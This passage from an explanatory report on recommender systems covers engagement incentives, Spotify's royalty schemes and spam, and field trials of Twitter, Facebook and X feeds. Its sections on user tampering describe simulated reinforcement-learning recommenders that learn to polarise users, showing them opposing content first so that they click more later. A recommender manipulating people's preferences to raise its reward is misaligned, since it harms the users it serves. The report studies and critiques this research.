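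Shirali proves that users who plan far enough ahead can steer the algorithm towards what they want, while the rest get what maximises engagement. They may have to plan a long way ahead, but much less so if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else for them. The "not interested" button on X is similar, and X gives it far more weight than a like. The result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the algorithm responds optimally to whatever strategy users adopt.

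Replacing engagement with a better measure of what users value would not remove every problem. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (2024) shows that a platform whose goal is exactly what benefits users can still affect them badly while it learns. Suppose two posts are equally good for users, but half of viewers react to the first and only one in twenty react to the second. The system gathers evidence about the first post ten times as fast. Depending on how the learning algorithm handles that difference, it may show one post far more often than the other.

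### Changing the user instead of the recommendations

In the models so far, the user's tastes stay fixed. But recommendations can also change what people want, which researchers call a preference shift. These shifts are often harmless. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives the example of a music service that leads someone to a new favourite album. Preference shifts are more worrying when a system can earn more reward by changing its users' tastes than by satisfying the ones they already have.

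*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how a system that predicts clicks can improve its accuracy either by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by changing what they like or by driving away those who are hard to predict. The paper uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any case in which an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. Such shifts can be good, as when an effective collision alarm reduces the number of collisions.

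The incentive is strongest under reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe how it could arise in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommendation affects the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can influence opinions and doing so raises its expected reward, which gives it an incentive to manipulate them. They say that a system exploits tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

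Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea in a simulation. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earned reward for clicks. Crucially, they programmed the simulation so that each article users saw from the opposing side made them more likely to click articles from their own side.

With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half, when the users were more partisan and clicked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly showed centrists what they already preferred. The same pattern appeared with users who were not part of its training.

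Giving up some clicks early can produce more clicks overall, as a rough calculation shows. A strongly left-wing user in the simulation starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. Showing this user seven right-wing articles instead of seven left-wing ones loses about 2.1 clicks on average. If that raises the chance of a click on a left-wing article to 75%, the simulation's maximum, the next fifteen left-wing articles get an average of 5.25 more clicks than they would have at 40%.

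Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarising effect in their simulation on social media research but greatly simplified it. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm will find and use such an effect if it exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people. A much cruder policy, which recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept recommending the most successful one, earned a similar reward, but repeated training kept producing the manipulative policy.

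### What short-horizon training rules out

Many recommenders learn only from the response to the item they have just shown. Under such training, showing a right-wing article to a left-wing user loses clicks, so the system gains nothing from the strategy in the simulation. This short-horizon training removes the direct reward for changing people now to get more clicks later, but recommendations can still change people as a side effect.

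Long-term incentives can also return through the way engineers select models. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a small game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner that maximises only its current score should never cooperate, and ordinary short-horizon learners almost never did. They then trained many learners side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners often began to cooperate, although nobody had changed the reward. Even without this selection, a simple method called Q-learning kept cooperating in three of five runs.

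They found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where showing users a topic always made them more interested in it. Selection among 20 learners improved predictions faster but also made users' interests drift sooner and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the small game but did not work well in the news simulation.

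A/B tests could have the same effect as this selection. A team might train its ranking model on immediate clicks but launch whichever version brings the most people back after a month. If one version does so by changing people's tastes, the company will choose it even if nobody intended that change. The comparison is only suggestive, because companies make fewer selections than the simulation did, and their results are noisier.

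### Estimating and penalising the shifts

Companies could try to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before they launch it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model of users on records of what a service showed them and what they chose. Engineers can then use the model to simulate how the same people's tastes would develop under a new recommender.

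Deciding which changes in taste are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues' method penalises a system when users choose items that look poor judged by either their original tastes or the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The random recommendations stand in for a world without a recommender.

They tested this on simulated users, designed so that some tastes were easier to satisfy than others. The table gives average scores over 1,000 simulated histories. The last two columns show how the items users chose score by the two reference points, so a low score there means tastes have moved a long way.

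| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training produced the most engagement and pushed users towards a narrow set of tastes. Short-horizon training moved them in the same direction, but less far. The penalty greatly reduced the long-horizon system's influence, but it also cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though few companies would accept it. The loss was about 14% when they trained on a learned model of users instead of the simulated users themselves. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026), which also used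 simulated users, reports that a recommender with a second module to discourage excessive sessions reduced addiction-like behaviour without losing engagement.

Neither reference point is neutral. Judged by original tastes, the listener's discovery of a favourite album looks suspicious. Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly argue that a system tied to an old profile would serve someone badly after they became interested in politics on their own. Carroll and colleagues present their "safe" shifts as a cautious starting point and accept that the method will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

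### What is known about deployed systems

Large companies use reinforcement learning in recommendation. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta that improved results on real services, but they wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had "yet to be measured". The evidence for deliberate tampering still comes mainly from simulations, because companies hold the data and outside studies seldom follow users for long.

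Field experiments can show that a feed changes people's attitudes, as the next sections discuss, but tampering is harder to establish. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, researchers would need to know what the same system would have learned if its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. A company could approximate that comparison with a model of its users, but outsiders would need access to the company's training data and reward settings. Finding that people became more partisan on a service does not show that the change increased the system's reward or that the system learned to cause it.

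### The "cursed equilibrium"

Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, argues that feeds can trap vulnerable people even when a company wants them to be happy. In game theory, players in a cursed equilibrium don't fully account for what other players' actions reveal. A typical example is a bidder who wins an auction without considering that everyone else thought the item was worth less. In *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, Cohen and Li (2022) extend the idea to games with several stages, where players learn from events they observe but neglect what they could infer from hypothetical ones.

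Firullo, interviewed in Rand and Hendrix (2025), *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms*, argues that a recommender cannot distinguish healthy enjoyment from obsession. Someone with an eating disorder may watch every video about dieting. The system treats this as a strong sign of interest and supplies more, which can deepen the obsession and lead to still more viewing. Firullo noticed this pattern on Instagram when she had an eating disorder. Each video about smoothies or exercise was acceptable by itself, so moderators had no reason to remove it, but she believes the constant supply was harmful.

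Firullo argues that the system misinterprets behaviour and then makes it worse, which combines the two problems described above. This remains a hypothesis, presented in a five-minute talk at a Stanford University conference, and the interview gives no measurements of how many people are affected.

Users can also draw mistaken conclusions from their feeds. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) includes a model in which people know that their feeds reflect their social group's tastes, so they infer what the group likes from what they see and consider that when deciding what to share. In the model, the proportion of toxic posts in a feed exactly matches the user's taste for them, so their inference is correct. But if a feed reflects what people cannot look away from, they will overestimate how much their peers like abuse, and may share more of it to fit in.

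Chancellor (2026) held design workshops with 21 people diagnosed with mental illness and found that they had developed their own theories of how their actions affected their feeds. They described an emotional disconnect between what they did on a platform and what it showed them, though the group was too small to show how common this is. When Chancellor asked them to design something better, they wanted more explicit control over what they saw and ways to put their engagement in context.

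## What do these incentives do to music and podcasts?

Audio services collect much the same data as video feeds. They record which tracks people skip and how soon, which they finish, which they save, and how long each session lasts. They also learn from the playlists people make. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) describes how Spotify trained a model on more than 850 million playlists to guess a missing song from the songs around it. In the resulting embedding, songs that people often put in the same playlist are close to each other, so "Yesterday" by the Beatles is near John Lennon's "Imagine". A person's taste profile is the average position of the songs they have played.

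### What a completed play means

TikTok users watch the screen, but music keeps playing without the listener's attention, often while they are cooking, driving or asleep. The listener may have loved a song that played to the end, or not heard it at all. Because skipping takes a small effort, a completed play of background music mostly means that the listener wasn't annoyed enough to skip it.

Suppose a service has to choose between a gentle piano piece and a song with an unusual voice. Ninety per cent of listeners let the piano piece finish, but only 1% save it. Seventy per cent let the song finish, and 15% save it. If the ranking score counts only completed plays, the piano piece ranks first, by 0.90 to 0.70. If the score also counts saves, the song ranks first only when a save has more than 1.43 times the weight of a completed play, because the song is 0.20 behind on completions and 0.14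 ahead on saves.

Session length favours the piano piece even more. If one skip in five makes the listener close the app, and sessions end for no other reason, a playlist of such piano pieces lasts an average of 50 tracks. A playlist of such songs lasts about 17, although listeners are fifteen times as likely to save one of the songs. Spotify does not publish its weights, so outsiders cannot tell how it handles such cases. A company can avoid the problem by giving more weight to saves, or to searches for an artist by name, but these are much rarer than completed plays.

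A track earns a royalty once it has played for 30 seconds, according to MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform*. That gives songwriters a reason to put the chorus earlier.

### The Spotify podcast experiment

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses an A/B test of personalised podcast recommendations that Spotify ran in spring 2019. The 852,937 participants were paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks, the second row of the app's home page offered them ten "Podcasts to Try". One group saw the podcasts most popular among users of their own gender, age band and country. The other group saw podcasts that a neural network predicted each user would follow, based on their music listening and demographic details. The row disappeared once someone played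 or followed a podcast.

The table shows how the group with personalised recommendations differed from the other group.

| Measure | Whole app | Home page | Rest of the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.9% | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Variety within each listener's podcasts | −11.5% | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% | +14.0% | no clear change |

Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of a person's listening by Shannon entropy, −Σ s ln s, where s is the share that falls in each of 13 categories, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their listening equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. The last row shows how far listeners' mixes of categories lie from the average mix. Each person's listening became less varied, and the differences between listeners grew.

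The 28.9% increase started from a low base. The comparison group streamed about eight podcasts per hundred users, and the personalised group streamed about ten. The increase came from people who would otherwise have streamed none, while those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer.

The fall in variety is harder to interpret because it covers only people who played at least one podcast. Spotify assigned people to the groups at random, but those who chose to listen were not a random selection. The personalised row may have attracted casual listeners who tried one show and stopped, which would lower the average even if nobody's habits had narrowed. The researchers therefore do not treat the 11.5% fall as a causal effect. They estimate instead that entropy fell by 0.070 among people who would have listened whichever list they saw. That is about the same as going from an even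 split between two categories to a split of 68 to 32.

Average variety rises if the calculation includes people who play no podcasts, because their variety counts as zero. A new listener who takes up true crime hears a narrower range of podcasts than other podcast listeners do, but a broader range than before. Both groups in the experiment saw a list that Spotify had chosen to increase listening, so the experiment did not compare an algorithm with free choice.

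The changes outside the home page matter because Spotify had altered nothing there. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may shift people's preferences, affecting what they later look for on their own. A simpler possibility is that someone who discovers a show on the home page returns to it the next day through the search box or their library.

### Narrower listening and loyalty

Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in music. They analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million paying Spotify users during 28 days in July 2019. They separated listening that users directed themselves, through searches, their own collections and other people's playlists, from listening that Spotify programmed. The programmed listening included curated playlists as well as personalised playlists and automatic radio stations, so it was not purely algorithmic.

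Their measure of diversity is the average similarity between each song a person played and the centre of that person's taste profile, so lower scores mean more diverse listening. The score is 1 if all the songs point in the same direction in the embedding, and 0.71 if the person divides their time equally between two songs at right angles to each other. Unlike entropy calculated on individual songs, this measure gives a different score to someone who plays two Beatles songs than to someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

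On Spotify, self-directed listening was typically much more diverse than programmed listening. Users whose listening became more diverse over time tended to move away from programmed listening. Among users who played similar numbers of songs, those with diverse tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service and up to 35 percentage points more likely to become paying subscribers.

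These are associations, and keen music fans probably explore more and keep their subscriptions longer whatever the recommender does. If diversity helps to keep customers, though, narrower listening could drive subscribers away too slowly for short A/B tests to detect, a possibility that Holtz and colleagues also raise about their podcast result. In a randomised trial, Anderson and colleagues found that ranking songs by their relevance to a user's tastes worked for everyone but helped much more with people whose tastes were narrow. A service could therefore probably offer listeners with broad tastes more variety with little immediate loss of engagement.

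Training the system to maximise satisfaction instead of raw use may not solve the problem. In a chapter of *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021), Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues, most of them at Spotify, compared four recommendation methods optimised for user satisfaction and found that satisfaction rose but diversity fell.

Other evidence is more mixed. *Follow the guides* (2021) sorted listeners into four types and found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could push diversity in opposite directions, depending on the type. It uses the term "filter niches" in preference to "filter bubbles". *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption* (Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth, 2025) still described the effect of algorithms on diversity as debated.

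Research from February 2025, described in the University of Melbourne's *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?*, supports the concern about narrowing. It covered 2.27 million tracks and 5,000 Spotify playlists from seven English-speaking countries. Algorithmic playlists for Australia relied heavily on global listening patterns and were less likely than editors' playlists to include diverse or regional music. The researchers found the same in Britain, and say the recommendations reinforce American dominance. These findings describe what the playlists contain and don't show what Australians play.

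The answer also depends on the comparison. A study by Datta and others, cited by Anderson and colleagues, followed people across several streaming services and found that streaming increased the amount and diversity of the music they heard. Personalised playlists may well be narrower than what people pick for themselves on Spotify, even though Spotify as a whole is broader than the CD collection it replaced.

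### Promotion in exchange for lower royalties

Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music share out royalties in proportion to plays, according to a commentary from King's College London. An artist with 1% of all plays is entitled to 1% of the money set aside for artists. The service has a financial reason to favour tracks that cost it less. If every track had the same terms, it would have no such reason, because the total it paid out would be the same whichever tracks people played.

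Discovery Mode is a Spotify programme in which rights holders accept a lower royalty in return for promotion by the recommender. Suppose a label normally earns $4 per thousand plays and gives up 30% on plays that come from recommendations. A song with 100,000 such plays now earns $280 instead of $400, and Spotify keeps the other $120. The label needs 43% more recommended plays to break even. If all its rivals join too, no song gains an advantage and every label earns 30% less from recommended plays. A label that stays out while the rest join may do even worse, so each has a reason to sign up even if all would prefer that the programme did not exist.

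The listener's loss is hard to detect. Suppose one song has a 72% chance of playing to the end and a discounted song has a 70% chance. A 5% boost raises the discounted song's score to 73.5 and puts it first. Listeners will rarely notice a difference of two percentage points, and managers may accept slightly fewer completed plays in exchange for a better margin.

Genevieve Capolongo, a Spotify subscriber, sued the company in November 2025 over Discovery Mode, which she called "modern payola", after the practice of paying radio stations to play records. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit*, she said she had long preferred music outside the mainstream but got recommendations full of Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. She wanted the court to make Spotify disclose when commercial considerations influence a recommendation. Her own claim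 was for about $5 to $21, but she sought to represent subscribers across the United States.

The court has not decided whether she was right. On 30 April 2026 Judge John Koeltl sent the dispute to private arbitration, because Capolongo had accepted Spotify's terms when she opened her account and kept using the service after two notices of changes. He dismissed the class claims for good, because the terms also bar class actions, and paused the rest of the case. The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* argues that this outcome may matter more than the allegation, since the court approved a system Spotify designed for handling complaints against itself. By June the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow was recruiting users with similar complaints and telling them they might be entitled to $500 or more, but it has since stopped taking new clients.

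Under Discovery Mode, Spotify promotes songs in exchange for lower royalties. The allegation is that Spotify deceives its users by presenting the results as personal recommendations. Capolongo's own recommendations are weak evidence for this, because a system based only on popularity would also suggest Drake. Only Spotify can measure how much payment changed what she heard, because that requires running the recommender with and without the Discovery Mode boost and comparing the results.

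### Cheaply licensed mood music

The journalist Liz Pelly reported that Spotify had tried to save on royalties more directly, by filling mood playlists with music by little-known or pseudonymous musicians, often in place of established artists. Her account appeared in *Harper's Magazine* as an excerpt from her book *Mood Machine*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews with industry insiders, former Spotify employees and musicians. CDM's *Liz Pelly's Spotify book reveals how company uses ghost content* calls such tracks "ghost content" and says that many listeners had already suspected the practice.

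Playlists for sleep, study or dinner are well suited to cheaper substitute tracks because listeners give them little attention. Suppose such a playlist gets 10 million plays a month at $4 per thousand, costing the service $40,000. If the service replaces half the tracks with music that costs half as much, the bill falls to $30,000. Listeners who would have objected to a bad song may not notice an unfamiliar pianist, so skips and session lengths stay the same. The cheaper playlist does as well as the old one on every measure in the A/B test, but the established pianists whose tracks were replaced lose plays and income.

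In a September 2025 post about AI, Spotify wrote that it "does not create or own music", that royalties depend on listener engagement, and that it treats all music equally, whatever tools people used to make it. This does not contradict Pelly's account, in which Spotify got the music from outside suppliers on better terms, because a company can have a reason to favour recordings it does not own.

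Pelly also makes a broader charge about how people listen. She found the phrase "reduce friction and cognitive work" while researching Spotify's internal approach to user experience, and told an audience at Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy that she hears it as "think less". Hearing Things' *Liz Pelly on the Impact of Her Anti-Spotify Book 'Mood Machine'* credits her with documenting how the company turned music into "a background concern".

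The evidence for this charge is much weaker than the evidence about narrower listening. An internal phrase can show what a company intended, but not how listeners changed. To measure that change, researchers would need to know how attentively the same people would have listened without the playlists, and play counts do not record attention. People also listened in the background long before streaming. *Follow the guides* compared streaming histories with popular French radio stations and found that the stations usually repeated songs more than streaming users did, though they often played more songs by less popular artists.

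Mack Hagood's *The Perfect Playlist Problem*, a podcast interview, presents Pelly's book as an argument that Spotify is really an advertising company that manipulates users to maximise their time on the service. That description fits Spotify's free version better than its subscriptions, which bring in most of the revenue. With subscribers, Spotify has a clearer reason to encourage background listening, because it can save money on each hour they spend playing cheap mood music.

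### AI-generated tracks and spam

People who upload spam exploit the way services divide royalties. If a pool of $1 million covers 250 million plays, every thousand plays earns $4. If spam tracks add another 25 million plays, the rate falls to $3.64 and about $91,000 moves from other rights holders to the spammers. The service pays out $1 million either way, so artists bear the direct loss. Very short tracks make the fraud more efficient. An hour of 31-second tracks produces 116 plays that qualify for a royalty, while an hour of three-and-a-half-minute songs produces 17.

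Spotify's payouts grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, which made such schemes more tempting. In its September 2025 post, the company listed mass uploads, duplicates, abuse of search terms and artificially short tracks among the spammers' methods, and said AI tools had made them easier. AI lets one person produce thousands of tracks, but a spammer can also upload the same human recording many times.

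Spotify has published three large figures on its response. The October 2026 figures below come from EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026).

| Announced | Tracks | What Spotify did | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | more than 75 million | removed them as spam | previous 12 months |
| October 2026 | more than 75 million | removed them for serious or repeated rule violations | not stated |
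| October 2026 | more than 50 million | excluded them from recommendations as spam or "slop" | 2026 |

Press reports have confused these categories. River (2026), in *Spotify Removes Over 50 Million AI 'Slop and Spam' Tracks*, describes tracks as removed when Spotify had only stopped recommending them. Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'*, applies the AI label to the other total, which Spotify defines as tracks that broke its rules. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, points out that the 50 million tracks may still be on the service. The two figures of 75 million may also overlap, so adding all three figures together would be a mistake.

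None of the figures measures how much people listened to these tracks. MusicRadar put Spotify's whole catalogue at around 100 million songs in 2025, so the removals are a very large share of uploads, but many of the removed tracks may have had almost no plays. The effect on artists' income depends on plays, and Spotify has not said how many the spam received.

Spotify checks for spam using track metadata, upload patterns, listener feedback and outside tools that detect AI-generated music. EconoTimes reports that Spotify also adjusted its recommender over six months after studying tracks that listeners ignored, rejected or skipped. These engagement signals help identify music that people dislike, but they are less useful for a bland track in a sleep playlist, because sleeping listeners don't skip tracks.

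Some AI-generated music also does well on ordinary measures such as streams. In 2025, streams of a fake band called the Velvet Sundown grew rapidly while its creators circulated AI-generated photographs of the supposed musicians (Fortune, 2026). A recommender trained only on plays would probably have promoted it.

Spotify now limits recommendations of music by artists who do not exist, even if the music holds listeners' attention. In August 2026 it introduced an "AI Persona" label for these artists' profiles and said it would leave their music out of both editorial and algorithmic recommendations, according to Stereogum. By October it had labelled thousands of profiles. A user who follows a labelled profile may still get its music in recommendations.

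The policy changes direction, though perhaps without contradicting Spotify's earlier position. In 2025 the company promised not to rank tracks lower because their makers disclosed using AI. It now says the badge "is about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made". A human singer who uses AI for every instrument can therefore remain eligible, while an invented singer with the same backing track cannot. Spotify admits that its detection is imperfect, so some real musicians will lose their recommendations by mistake.

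Listeners' stated preferences support the restrictions. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) cites a study by the entertainment data company Luminate that found declining interest in AI music, particularly among the youngest listeners. But people who say they don't want AI music may still leave it playing while they work, so a service that relied only on play counts would miss their objection.

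Podcasts differ because their makers earn mostly from adverts or sponsors, not from a shared pool of royalties. A machine-made podcast can take listeners from other shows, but it does not directly reduce what those shows earn per play.

In May 2026 Spotify also announced a paid feature, developed with Universal Music Group, that would let subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by artists who opt in and receive payment. Kołodziej (2026), in *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, objects that the company is fighting one distortion while profiting from another, and expects the remixes to favour songs that are already popular. Unlike spam, these tracks would earn money for the original artists and extra revenue for Spotify. They might also take plays from new songs, depending partly on whether Spotify lets its recommender promote them.

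## Do engagement-ranked feeds change what people see and believe?

Researchers who study the political effects of feeds usually compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Some measure exposure, meaning what appears on people's screens, and others measure whether opinions change. Engagement ranking clearly changes exposure, but its effect on opinions is harder to detect and more disputed.

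### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023, a few weeks before the company published its ranking formula, and describe the audit in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They recruited 806 American users and registered their hypotheses in advance. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers separately fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed.

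Participants then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order. They judged the emotions of each post's author, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If they considered a post political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other political side, and how it made them feel about each side.

The table shows how the algorithm's posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

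| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Reader wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
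| Reader wants posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random post from the algorithmic feed was angrier than a random post from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The figure would be about 70% for political posts and about 57% for a difference of 0.24. The algorithm therefore made people's feeds angrier and more hostile, but it did not fill them with anger or hostility.

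The last two rows matter most for engagement optimisation. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the algorithmic feed, yet participants barely preferred its posts overall and liked its political posts less than the chronological ones. The models in an earlier section predict this gap between behaviour and stated preference. The gap doesn't prove that people read angry posts on impulse, because some may enjoy a political fight and not want to admit it in a survey.

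The algorithm's posts made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the posts to leave readers happier and less angry, since companies favour versions of the algorithm that bring people back.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty posts by what that person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may dislike hostility more when it targets their own side.

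The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the audit covered only the top of the feed at one moment. The results were similar when the AI model GPT-4, rather than the participants, rated the posts' content. The comparison with the chronological feed is also imperfect, because people follow some accounts only after the algorithm has shown them. The audit treats following those accounts as the user's free choice, so it may understate the algorithm's effect over several years.

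### Comments and rank on Reddit

Reddit's r/popular feed shows everyone the same list of trending posts, so researchers can study the ranking without knowing who follows whom. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes for eleven months in 2022 and 2023, and analysed a sample of 10,000 posts.

A post with twice as many comments as another had 92% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, and one with twice as many recent votes had 161% higher odds. The tone of the comments mattered much less. A post with twice the share of "undesired" comments, meaning those that software had classed as toxic or that someone had removed, had 3% higher odds of staying in the top 50 and 17% higher odds of staying in the top 10.

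The feed appears to promote posts with almost any kind of activity, including arguments. Posts near the top had a slightly higher proportion of undesired comments, but the researchers could not tell whether the comments raised the posts or the high position attracted the comments. In their model, posts with more net upvotes also dropped out sooner, an unexplained result which suggests that the model leaves out something important.

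To isolate the effect of position, Chan, Saha and colleagues (*The Ranking Effect*, 2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's r/popular feed and asked which posts they would like to read. Within each set of screenshots, the same ten posts appeared in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being chosen by about 40%. If 30% of people would choose a post at the top, about 20% would choose it in one of those lower positions.

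In this experiment, ranking changed what people paid attention to, but participants did not rate a post as more relevant, trustworthy or well made when it appeared higher. Few said that position had influenced them.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram trials

Meta and outside academics ran the largest experiments on feeds and opinions during the 2020 American presidential election. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

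*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the main trial, which involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. From late September to late December, the researchers gave some of them a chronological feed and left the rest with the usual algorithm.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both services. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they saw fewer posts with abuse or slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

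None of this detectably changed what people knew about politics, how far apart they stood on issues, or their affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own political side and towards the other).

Two related trials changed the content of the Facebook feed more directly and also found no effect on polarisation. In one trial of about 23,000 users, Guess and other researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group. They saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but also knew less about current events, because most reshared news came from trustworthy sources. The other trial, of 23,377 users, cut what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*).

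These results are strong evidence about the changes the researchers made. The trials were large enough to detect an average shift in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, which is very small for a single experiment but larger than the long-term trend would produce in three months. Boxell and colleagues (2022) estimate that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.007 every three months if spread evenly. Even if a feed had caused the whole rise at that pace, a three-month trial of this size could not have detected its effect.

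There are other reasons to doubt that feeds drove the whole rise. The rise began decades before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it was fastest among the groups of Americans least likely to be online. Many other countries with similar services have not had the same trend.

### The emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm

During the main trial, Meta changed the algorithm the researchers were using for comparison. After the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud by making untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures in their paper.

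Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate the effect of the emergency measures. They counted views of links to more than a thousand news outlets and found that the untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may explain much of that gap.

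For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 59. Without a 24% reduction, it would have contained about 78, so a rough correction shrinks the gap from 41% to 22%. The real correction could be smaller, because the trial started almost six weeks before the election. It could also be larger, because election misinformation was probably surging at the time, which made the fall look smaller. The two groups of researchers also defined untrustworthy content differently, so their percentages cannot be combined precisely.

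According to Beckwith (2024), in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*, Guess and colleagues replied in *Science* and accepted that their comparison feed had changed. They said this limited how far the results apply to other periods but did not invalidate the study. That defence is sound for what the trial measured, since both groups used Facebook over the same weeks and only the feed differed. But the trial does not show that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, though some have cited it as evidence of this. The finding of no effect on opinions also applies to a feed that Meta had deliberately made less inflammatory for part of the trial.

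The dispute exposes a weakness in all such research. Companies don't register changes to their algorithms the way academics register their plans before an experiment. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its feed while it knows researchers are watching, but they don't show that Meta changed its feed for that reason.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta trials took the algorithm away from people who were already used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested switching people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, which was possible because X lets users choose between the two. The researchers worked without the company's cooperation.

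In the summer of 2023 the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. About three-quarters already used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed them again. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey, including 1,206 who had used the chronological feed before the study.

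The first two columns of figures cover people who started on the chronological feed. The last two show the effects of switching in each direction, in percentage points. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
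| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
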